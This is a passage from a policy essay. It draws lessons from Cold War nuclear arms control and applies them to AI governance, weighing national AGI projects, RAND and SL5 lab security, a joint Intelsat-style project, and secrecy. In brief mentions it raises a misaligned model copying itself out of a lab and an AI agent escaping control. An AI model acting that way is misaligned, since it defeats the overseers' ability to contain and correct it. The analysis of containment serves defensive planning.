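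American officials presented the 1963 treaty as a product of that strength. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators the ban might widen the American lead, because the United States was better at testing underground. McNamara also told the West German chancellor that Western military power had made the treaty possible. Khrushchev's failure in Cuba had also persuaded him to give up confrontation and seek an agreement. This is some of the best evidence that American strength led Moscow to negotiate.

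But by the time of the treaty, President Kennedy no longer thought he could use the lead to win. He had realised that an American first strike would not meaningfully limit the damage the Soviet Union could do in return.

Moscow also gave up little. Both countries moved their testing underground, and more than half of the tests the United States conducted between 1945 and 1980 came after the treaty. A complete ban would have required inspections, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The final treaty did not cover underground tests. By accepting the treaty's modest limits, the Soviet Union made it harder for West Germany to develop a bomb. Cameron describes an unwritten bargain in which West Germany would stay non-nuclear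 and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fits neither the monopoly nor the parity explanation well, because the two superpowers were mainly restricting other countries. China tested a bomb in October 1964, and both governments feared that many more countries would follow. As concessions, Washington quietly dropped a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet, and Moscow stopped insisting on language that would have ended NATO's existing arrangements for sharing nuclear weapons. Both promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament, but neither promised to cut its own arsenal.

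The American stockpile had just peaked, at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to Pentagon figures quoted in *Number of Nuclear Warheads* (Tsui, 2000). But both countries wanted the treaty for the same reason, so it is hard to see what difference the size of the American lead made.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

Neither treaty limited the arsenals of the two superpowers. The superpowers agreed to such limits only in 1972, after a huge Soviet build-up. In the mid-1960s the Johnson administration had proposed limits on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. Soviet leaders at first rebuffed the proposal, but became more interested as their arsenal grew. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok, who thinks they wanted to turn their new military power into diplomatic influence and prestige.

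The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements, together called SALT I. One froze the number of long-range missiles on each side for five years. The other, the ABM Treaty, limited each country to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one. With defences this limited, neither country could hope to stop the other's retaliation after a first strike.

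This was parity only in a loose sense, because which side was ahead depended on what people counted. The Soviet Union had about 37% more missiles, but the United States had nearly 60% more warheads because it had begun to fit several to each missile and aim them at different targets. SALT I didn't limit these multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs.

Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger deliberately left MIRVs out, hoping to regain superiority. Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, had warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Kieninger calls the policy self-defeating. Moscow might not have accepted a ban, but Washington gained only a few years' advantage without one.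 MIRVs also made crises more dangerous, because a single missile that struck first could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

Washington's route to the ABM Treaty was just as complicated, because officials who disagreed about missile defence ended up wanting a low limit on sites. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, explains that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted twelve defence sites because they expected American technology to be far better than the Soviet Union's. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first part of the programme only when the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest soon, so they decided to hold the Soviet Union to the small number of sites that Congress would allow at home. Diplomats and arms control officials wanted a low limit because they thought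 missile defence was dangerous whoever had it.

Moscow accepted the low limit in principle in 1970. When Laird and Packard began to think that Congress would fund four sites after all, they pushed for four American sites to one Soviet site. The Soviet negotiators held out for equality, and Nixon and Kissinger eventually agreed.

The next treaty, SALT II, set equal limits in 1979, but they were so high that the Soviet Union could have added 1,200 weapons. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate.

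### INF and START

In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile that could reach Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding both to deploy new American missiles and to offer talks. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated both sides' missiles of this kind. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Moscow gave up missiles it already had, and more than twice as many as Washington did. This looks like a clear success for the view that new weapons get a rival to negotiate, but the Soviet Union was not short of nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, put the world's total at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The American stockpile had never exceeded 31,255 and the other nuclear powers had few, so the Soviet stockpile must have been larger than the American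 one.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute credits Mikhail Gorbachev, who thought the military build-up was bankrupting and isolating his country. In its account, the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, did more to block agreements than to produce them. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on the shield. Njolstad thinks the renewed American search for superiority probably helped speed the Soviet collapse. These accounts partly agree. American spending may have made an expensive rivalry harder to sustain, but a new leader still had to decide to end it.

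Gorbachev's government also became more willing to admit inspectors. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) explains that earlier Soviet leaders had feared openness would undermine their authority at home as well as expose military secrets.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later. The United States had sought deep cuts and thorough inspections for twenty years, but got them only when the rivalry was nearly over.

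### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Isachenkov (2023) reports in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that in March 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. The treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries without agreed limits on long-range weapons for the first time in decades.

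Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a while. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a better deal that would include China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought, but they announced no arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

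China's refusal to negotiate fits the parity theory, since China is weaker than the United States and Russia. The current lack of a treaty between those two is a problem for the theory, because they have been roughly equal for half a century.

### Three explanations and the cases that fit them badly

Kissinger gave senators the parity explanation in June 1972, saying that each country could destroy the other, so more weapons no longer brought more usable political strength. This explains why Moscow resisted limits on its arsenal while it was behind and accepted them once it had caught up. It fits the 1963 test ban poorly if parity means equal numbers, but better if parity means that neither side can use its advantage to win, as Kennedy believed by then. That kind of parity has lasted ever since, yet SALT II failed and New START ended, so it may be necessary for a treaty that limits both arsenals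 but clearly isn't enough.

Another explanation is that American strength, or the threat of new American weapons, forced Moscow to negotiate. Supporters can point to the INF Treaty and to the ABM Treaty, since Soviet leaders were glad to avoid an expensive race in missile defence that they expected to lose. The Baruch Plan is a counterexample, as is the Soviet refusal of Johnson's first offer, which he made when the United States was still well ahead.

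The history of particular weapons suggests a narrower version of this claim. The threat of a new weapons programme helped to produce a treaty when Washington was willing to trade the programme away. It traded missile defence in 1972, partly because Congress would not fund much of it, and the new missiles in Europe in 1987. It would not give up MIRVs in the talks that led to the 1972 agreement, and it got no limit on Soviet MIRVs. The Reykjavik summit ended without a deal after Washington refused to give up Reagan's missile shield.

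Maurer argues that governments pursue arms control for disarmament, stability or advantage, and often for more than one at once. A government seeking advantage tries to limit its rival more tightly than itself, or to restrict the weapons its rival makes best. People sometimes cite Maurer's work to support the argument from strength, but it explains why Laird and Packard could support a treaty and doesn't show that being ahead makes the other side sign. Laird and Packard got the low limit when they asked for equality, and nothing when they asked for four sites to one.

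Egel and Vaynman argue that diplomats worry too much about symmetry, and cite two unequal agreements, the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Maurer adds the 1922 naval treaty, which allowed the United States ten tons of battleships for every six of Japan's. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan an advantage close to home. These examples show that a weaker state will sometimes accept unequal terms, but they give little reason to expect it to accept them for long. Germany and Japan both cheated on their limits between the wars, and the Iran deal soon broke down.

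A third group of explanations concerns domestic politics. By 1971, Cameron writes, Nixon was failing to end the war in Vietnam and needed a success, so the White House sped up the arms talks. Congress did as much as Moscow to decide how many defence sites the United States would have. Gorbachev wanted to save the Soviet economy. Domestic politics also helps explain failures, since opposition to SALT II was already strong before the invasion of Afghanistan.

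Public pressure alone achieved much less. People had been protesting against nuclear tests for years before 1963. In the early 1980s half a million demonstrators gathered in Central Park in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, but the superpowers signed no arms control treaty until 1987. Domestic politics seems to explain when leaders made a deal, and on what terms, better than it explains why both governments could gain from one. This explanation is also hard to disprove, because a historian can find some domestic pressure behind almost any decision.

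Eight cases can't settle the matter. A treaty's success might depend on parity, satellites that can count missiles, strong domestic pressure, and a leader who wants to end the rivalry. If each of these four factors is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, twice the number of cases. The cases also aren't independent. Nearly all involve the same two governments, and diplomats built the later treaties on definitions and counting rules from the earlier ones.

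Satellite surveillance is a particular problem for the parity explanation. Egel and Vaynman point out that it let the superpowers check some agreements in the 1970s without inspectors. Parity and this much easier way of checking compliance arrived at almost the same time, so nobody can be sure how much each contributed to SALT I.

### What carries over to AI

The most serious limit to the nuclear comparison is that countries may never reach stable parity in AI. A country that gets nuclear weapons late can still deter one that got them first, because even a modest arsenal can destroy cities if it survives an attack. The American monopoly lasted four years and gave Washington no permanent control over Moscow. If an early lead in superintelligence allowed one country to stop all others from catching up, there would be no AI equivalent of the 1972 arms control agreements. Daley argues that a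 race for a lasting monopoly may therefore provide no basis for restraint comparable to the parity and mutual vulnerability of the superpowers.

Daley thinks a modest agreement, in which each side warns the other of large training runs, is most plausible while neither can be sure that a lead will last. This is an argument against Aschenbrenner's plan to wait until an American victory is clear. If Ding is right that powerful technologies spread slowly, a lead in AI will be less decisive and nuclear history will be a better guide.

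Negotiators at the United Nations in 1946 also knew from Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon did to a city, but they still did not agree on international control. Zaidi and Dafoe, in an extract in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, warn that future technologies may cause no such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control them. They also find that a sense of international crisis can make radical proposals acceptable, which is close to Mowshowitz's hope for Plan A.

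An AI agreement could repeat the MIRV mistake. SALT I limited missiles because satellites could count them, and the two sides then competed by putting more warheads on each missile. An AI agreement would probably limit the computing used for training because inspectors can measure it. Competition could then move to better algorithms, which MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent, or, as Daley notes, to letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

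Some writers conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that governments should start with narrower measures. *The failed plan to centralize the nukes* suggests that targeted measures may be far more feasible than giving one authority a monopoly on a dangerous technology. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, says the plan failed because countries were reluctant to give up sovereignty. The test ban supports starting with narrower measures, since the superpowers agreed on it only after leaving out underground tests. But the number of warheads kept rising for more than twenty years afterward. The world survived those years, but if partial limits on AI left the most dangerous research alone, governments might not have as long to extend them.

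China's refusal to join nuclear talks may be a more immediate warning. China is behind in AI too, and its officials could use the same argument against an equal cap on training or equal cuts in compute. They might still accept a ceiling that left China room to catch up, but an American government seeking a lead would least want to sign that kind of deal.

The ABM Treaty came closer than any other agreement in this history to suiting both those who wanted an American lead and those who wanted restraint. It gave officials who feared missile defence strict limits at once, while letting officials who wanted it for the United States continue research and some testing. Either country could also withdraw. Maurer argues that the compromise worked because the first group believed it had closed off a dangerous technology for good, while the second was waiting for a better time to build it. The United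 States withdrew in 2002, thirty years after signing. An AI agreement with the same exit clause and freedom to continue research might end much sooner, because a government could use the research to prepare a new model and start training it as soon as it withdrew.

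## A national project with hardened labs, or a joint international project?

The United States could build AGI in a national project behind heavy security, or it could build AGI with other countries and share control. A joint project would differ from nuclear treaties, which limited weapons that each country had built for itself. A national project suits a race-to-lead roadmap. A joint project can also suit that roadmap if its members want to beat China, or it can suit a roadmap for restraint if China is a member.

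### From a Manhattan Project to control over releases

In November 2024, Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan-style AGI programme. It wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the priority access to scarce supplies that the Pentagon gives its most urgent work. Private companies would still have built the AI.

Five months later, Harris and Harris (2025), the founders of the American consultancy Gladstone AI, described what such a project would need in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They drew on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab staff, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, so the United States has no real lead until it secures them.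 They fear that when an American lab gets close to superintelligence, China will copy what it needs, quietly sabotage the lab, and let its own companies complete the work.

The project Harris and Harris propose would start with a new data centre designed to be secure from the start, because many parts of existing ones come from China. It would have a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. It would also disrupt rival projects abroad. Their claim about Chinese penetration of AI labs relies heavily on unnamed insiders, and parts of the published report are redacted. They also cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI secrets for Chinese companies. These cases show that the threat is real, but not that it has reached every lab.

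Marsh doubts that an American-only project would solve alignment, especially if the people designing and leading it didn't treat that as a priority.

The US government has not started such a project. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is scientific research. The Department of Energy is to combine federal data with the national laboratories' supercomputers, train scientific models, and use AI agents to speed up experiments. Companies still develop the most capable general-purpose models.

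In 2026 the government took more control over who may use frontier models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for* traces this to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April. On 2 June an executive order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and said it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The American public also lost access until 1 July.

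OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. In July CNBC reported that officials were also choosing which companies and agencies would get new models first (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

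Critics with quite different politics call this a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) did so in June, and the Center for American Progress did so in August. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully require licences without a statute authorizing it. The system therefore depends partly on companies' fear of being treated as Anthropic was.

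These controls do little of what Harris and Harris wanted. They govern who may use a finished model but don't protect its weights during training. But they give allies a reason to worry about relying on American AI. The government has kept its framework secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto*, asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British think tank RUSI, calls the present standards for access fragmented and ad hoc.

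### Five security levels

People discussing lab security mostly use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. Each security level (SL) on the scale describes the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
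|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Central control of encryption keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, disgruntled employees and industrial spies | Tight limits on access to weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
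| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND says only that a system at the top level, SL5, "could plausibly be claimed" to stop those operations. In 2024 it thought SL5 could not yet be achieved. The experts agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

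In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed security requirements. They belong to a non-profit task force, and senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. The requirements are designed for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The network would have no connection to the outside world. The weights would be kept in even more isolated enclaves within it, each confined to a single building and running only approved code. The buildings would have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio emissions, and double doors that admit one person at a time. They would have no windows except those required by safety codes, and wireless devices would be banned.

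Staff would fall into five ranks. Only people in the top rank could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. They would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, be checked again every 13 months, and accept restrictions on their work after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough. Companies may need access to government information, or new legal powers, to find a well-prepared spy.

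The chips also have to change so that they decrypt weights only internally. Control of the surrounding computer would then not give a thief a readable copy. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on a separate processor for this protection, and designers need years to build in better features.

One defence uses the sheer size of the weights. If they take up *W* gigabytes and the enclave physically cannot release more than *B* gigabytes a day, a thief who has beaten every other defence still needs

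*W* / *B* days.

With a transfer limit of one gigabyte a day, stealing two terabytes would take about five and a half years. These numbers are only illustrative, but RAND says frontier weights already take up terabytes. The limit would also make it hard to train one model across several sites, because staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

Research methods lack this protection, because a researcher can remember a good idea. A later RAND report explains that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people, which makes it much harder to contain than weights. If better algorithms matter as much as Kaplan thinks, even an SL5 lab could lose much of its lead through its staff.

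Today's labs are far below that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3 in 2026. The same article says that in April, unauthorised users reportedly used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. Using a model is much less serious than stealing its weights, but the attack did not require a state. In August 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that leading companies claimed their security could keep extremists from acquiring weights, a much lower standard than stopping states. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack independent audits.

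The schedule is another problem. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It designed the standard mainly for labs that are close to automating AI research, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. If both dates are right, the models most worth stealing will exist for a year or more before anyone can protect them properly. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 sooner, without requiring the government to take over AI development.

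### Designs for a joint project

The most familiar model for a joint project is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its founding convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results. A similar AI laboratory could give many countries a real say. But particle physics, unlike AI, has few military uses, and a laboratory that had to publish its results could not keep dangerous AI from a thief or a rival.

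The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be much more closed. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work elsewhere, heavily protect the consortium's laboratory and share the benefits. They could still make narrow AI for particular tasks. MAGIC combines a coordination roadmap with a laboratory, so it would need the same chip inspections as a halt. The proposal leaves aside whether governments would agree.

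*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a more detailed plan that would give the United States much more power. Forethought calls the proposal tentative and models the project on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites.

The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make it easier for China to join later. Members could not train models using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission. Countries outside the project that accepted the same limit would get access to some models, a share of the profits and promises to respect their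 sovereignty. Countries that refused would be shut out of trade in AI.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, the other founders together 15%, and countries that kept to the limit 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies could not vote. A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

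The requirement for two-thirds of the votes might not restrain Washington. If companies bought the whole 23% and nobody counted their shares, the United States would have

52 / (52 + 15 + 10) = 67.5%

of the votes, just over two-thirds. Its allies' real protection is the other requirement, which means that at least six of the nine founders must agree. Forethought's draft treaty leaves that requirement out. An ally negotiating such a treaty would want to put it back.

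Other safeguards, which don't depend on votes, are meant to stop the US government from seizing the project once it has AGI. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders could shut down its data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would hold one part of the encrypted weights, and at least six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them.

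Forethought expects the United States to join partly because the project would entrench American dominance. It wants the project to attempt training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would, so that the members are far enough ahead to pause if necessary. If China stayed out, the project would be an allied race-to-lead roadmap with better checks on Washington. It would be closer to a coordination roadmap if China joined and accepted inspections, although Chinese leaders would have to accept an American majority.

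### Foreign colleagues and foreign inspectors

Many of the people a joint project needs would count as security risks in a national project. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing uses family and financial ties to recruit spies. The SL5 draft requires staff from the third rank upward to report foreign contacts, which in a joint project would include their colleagues.

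Nationality is an imperfect guide to loyalty. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British scientist, and Theodore Hall, an American physicist, both spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its atomic bombs. Excluding foreigners would reduce some risks, but the project would lose many capable people. Forethought thinks foreign researchers, and some Americans, may be more willing to work on a project that no single country controls.

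More countries could also mean more leaks. One comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, an earlier Forethought paper, argues that a multinational project might find it impossible to stop the technology from spreading. Suppose that each of nine countries keeps a full copy of the weights and has a 10% chance of losing it to a thief. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

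1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%.

If each country instead holds one part of the weights and a thief needs six, the chance of theft falls below 0.01%. In this respect, joint control could protect the weights better than a national project with only one keeper. The calculation is too optimistic, because the same weakness might expose several countries' parts, and the parts must be combined whenever the model runs. But the chips that Thiergart and colleagues want would protect the weights while they are combined, so better chips would help a joint project as much as a national one.

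The shutdown switches are harder to combine with strong security. Each founding government needs to be able to stop the data centres without the others blocking it, but a hacker who gained control of one government's switch could use it for sabotage. The SL5 draft is meant to prevent attacks on availability, such as a forced shutdown, as well as theft.

A hardened site could still admit foreign inspectors, because the draft lets people without the top rank enter protected areas with an escort who has it. The inspectors could count chips and check records on computers inside the building without connecting its network to the outside. There would still be arguments about what they may learn there, especially if the research itself is secret.

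The conflict is sharper if a government hides the site altogether. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller considers how a state can avoid an attack on its AGI project. It can make an attack difficult by hardening or hiding its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival by sharing information or technology. A government can reassure a rival by letting inspectors visit a hardened site, but not a site it is hiding.

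### Britain and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Supporters of a national project could promise to share control later. The atomic partnership between Britain and the United States is a good test of such a promise because the two countries were close allies and started with much of the same knowledge.

In 1941 British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and told the Americans. Roosevelt suggested a coordinated or even joint effort, but the British responded coolly because they thought they were ahead. By 1943 the American project was much larger, and Washington restricted what it told Britain. Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation that August in the Quebec Agreement. Each promised not to use the bomb against third parties, or give them information about it, without the other's consent. British scientists then joined the work at Los Alamos. In September 1944 the two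 leaders also agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war unless both countries agreed to end it.

Atomic cooperation between the United States and Britain did not continue after the war. On 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch presented his plan for international control, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. The act moved the American programme from military to civilian control and prohibited sharing most atomic information with other countries, including Britain. Most members of Congress didn't know about the wartime agreements with Britain. The arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working in Canada, had strengthened the case for secrecy earlier that year.

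Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. A limited arrangement in 1948 restored some exchanges, but Britain gave up its right to be consulted about using the bomb. Fuchs's arrest in 1950 set back talks on closer cooperation. Full exchange of weapons information resumed only in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

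The American project did open up again, but only after 12 years, when its partner had already built the weapon. Each country had lost interest in sharing when it thought it was ahead. A promise to China would probably be weaker, because China is a rival and has no history of working with American scientists on a secret weapon. The case shows that a president's private promise is poor protection for a partner once the technology works. It can't prove that every national project will stay closed, and the spy scandals made this one harder to reopen.

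Intelsat had a better result. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States shared control of a satellite network with its allies, although it could have built one alone. The United States wanted influence in developing countries and feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a network serving only rich countries. The first agreements, in 1964, gave the United States about 60% of the votes, but the most important decisions also needed some support from its allies. The United States also promised to negotiate permanent rules later. Those rules took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%, and started to transfer management from an American company to Intelsat itself.

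The promise to Intelsat's members was public and part of an international agreement, whereas the promise to Britain was secret, so Congress could overturn it without knowing it existed. The technology also differed, because Intelsat carried mostly civilian traffic and armed forces built separate satellites for their secrets. American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. A joint AGI project would have to share the kind of militarily sensitive technology that Intelsat's members kept to themselves.

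Allies also have bargaining power that Britain lacked by 1946. The United States still depends on a Dutch company for the most advanced chipmaking machines and on Taiwan to make most of its best chips. Allies could demand a permanent role in the project in return for supplying these machines and chips. Their position would weaken if American companies accumulated enough chips or learned to make them at home, so allies have reason to negotiate before AGI exists.

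### Why an agreement also needs strong security

People who want an agreement have good reason to support hardened labs. A treaty can limit who may train a powerful model, but somebody who steals the finished weights doesn't need to train it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief would also need to know the model's design, but could perhaps infer it from the weights. Even inspectors who did everything right could miss the theft, because running one stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it.

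Theft could also break an agreement that both governments wanted to keep. If a terrorist group or a third country stole a dangerous model, the United States and China might each resume training to defend themselves. If Chinese spies stole an American model, Washington would have to assume Beijing could use it in secret. Better security would make a pause under a treaty safer for the country that was ahead.

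Hardening might also help contain the AI. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the same defences to work against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself elsewhere, although their first draft has no measures specifically for that danger.

Strong protection of weights is compatible with Plan A's policy of publishing nearly all research. The SL5 draft makes some of its building requirements depend on whether a lab wants to protect only weights and encryption keys or also its research methods. A government could protect only the weights and keys and let foreign researchers study how companies trained the models. Someone seeking an American lead would probably want to protect the methods too.

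### Whether weak security gives useful visibility

Marsh sees a possible drawback to hardened labs, because "bad security is kind of like transparency". If Chinese spies can get into American labs, Beijing has some idea of how close the labs are to superintelligence. If the work moved to an SL5 site, Beijing might not know that AI was rapidly improving itself inside. Chinese leaders could then learn of an American breakthrough too late to negotiate, or wrongly believe one had happened and attack.

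Kreps, writing in the same collection as Mueller, gives some support to this worry. She thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI may be more dangerous than AGI itself, because governments can misjudge what their rivals have. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies that a fast race is itself dangerous because it encourages people to neglect safety. If Kreps is right, cutting off a rival's information could be harmful even if the labs behave responsibly.

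Weak security might also slow the race. A company or government has less reason to pay for a better model if a rival will soon steal it. Leading labs show little sign of this effect in 2026. They have roughly SL3 protection and are still spending heavily to get ahead. They earn money from customers even if China copies their work, so theft would have to take away much more of the benefit before they stopped spending so much.

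Espionage has serious faults as a substitute for inspection. A spy who can see a model's test results may also be able to steal the model. The information goes to whichever government has the best hackers, and neither side can be sure what the other knows. Finding nothing in one company's files doesn't rule out a secret project elsewhere. Harris and Harris think Beijing may sometimes know more about OpenAI's advances than Washington does, because American agencies don't spy on American companies. Poorly secured labs can therefore leave a government less informed than the rival with which it would have to negotiate a treaty.

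The argument is more convincing when applied to hiding the most secure sites without offering anything in return. Raising a lab to SL3 only slightly reduces what Beijing can see, because that level isn't designed to stop its best spies. At SL4 and above, the United States would be blocking espionage that might have reassured China, but it could replace the lost information by declaring large training runs and allowing visits to data centres. An inspector could confirm how much computing a site was doing without getting a copy of the model, whereas no government can expect a successful spy to leave the model uncopied.

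## Classified research or openness that reassures rivals?

A government that lets inspectors into a hardened lab still has to decide what they may learn there, and what to tell its allies and the public. AI labs hold several kinds of information, and plans to win the AI race and plans to restrain it disagree about only some of them.

| Information | To build a lead | To reach an agreement | Conflict |
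|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Keep secret | Keep secret | None |
| Training methods | Keep secret | Publish nearly all (*AI 2040*) or ban the dangerous research (MIRI) | Direct |
| Test results | Publish some, but hide what would help hackers | Share enough to set limits together | Partial |
| Incidents, such as an AI agent escaping control | Warn rivals about a few shared dangers | Report quickly and fully | Small |
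| Size and location of data centres | Hide military or secret sites | Declare every large site | Only over hidden sites |

Neither side wants model weights to leak. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, so a government loses little by declaring them unless it is also building secret ones. The sharpest conflict is over training methods. A rival can use a method as soon as its researchers understand it, but outsiders may need to understand it too in order to judge whether the next model is dangerous.

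### The case for classification

Even a lab with strong security can lose its training methods through its staff. Companies rely on contracts and their own security teams to prevent leaks. Classification would add government background checks and the threat of prison for leakers.

Someone who wants to restrain AI might favour secrecy too. Google published the transformer in 2017, and companies around the world built on it. If labs had to keep such discoveries to themselves, the field would probably move more slowly, and fewer people could use a dangerous method.

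American nuclear research is the obvious precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about nuclear weapons, their fuel and nuclear power secret from the start, unless the government chose to release it. Most other information becomes an official secret only when an official classifies it. Officials have applied the Act's rule even to ideas that private citizens worked out without seeing government documents, so people call such information "born secret".

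Besides causing the break with Britain, the rule kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress loosened it in 1954. It was also hard to enforce. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, and no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

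A born-secret rule would probably work less well for AI than for nuclear research. In 1946 the American government controlled the country's nuclear factories and materials, so an outsider with a good idea could do little with it. AI research happens in companies and universities around the world, and anyone can rent chips to test an idea. Officials would also have to draw a line between dangerous AI research and ordinary computer science, and alignment researchers outside the leading labs would lose access to work they need to study.

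The rule could also obstruct an agreement, since an American lab might break the law by showing its training records to a Chinese inspector. Congress could make an exception, but it was slow to do so even for Britain.

### What the US government keeps secret

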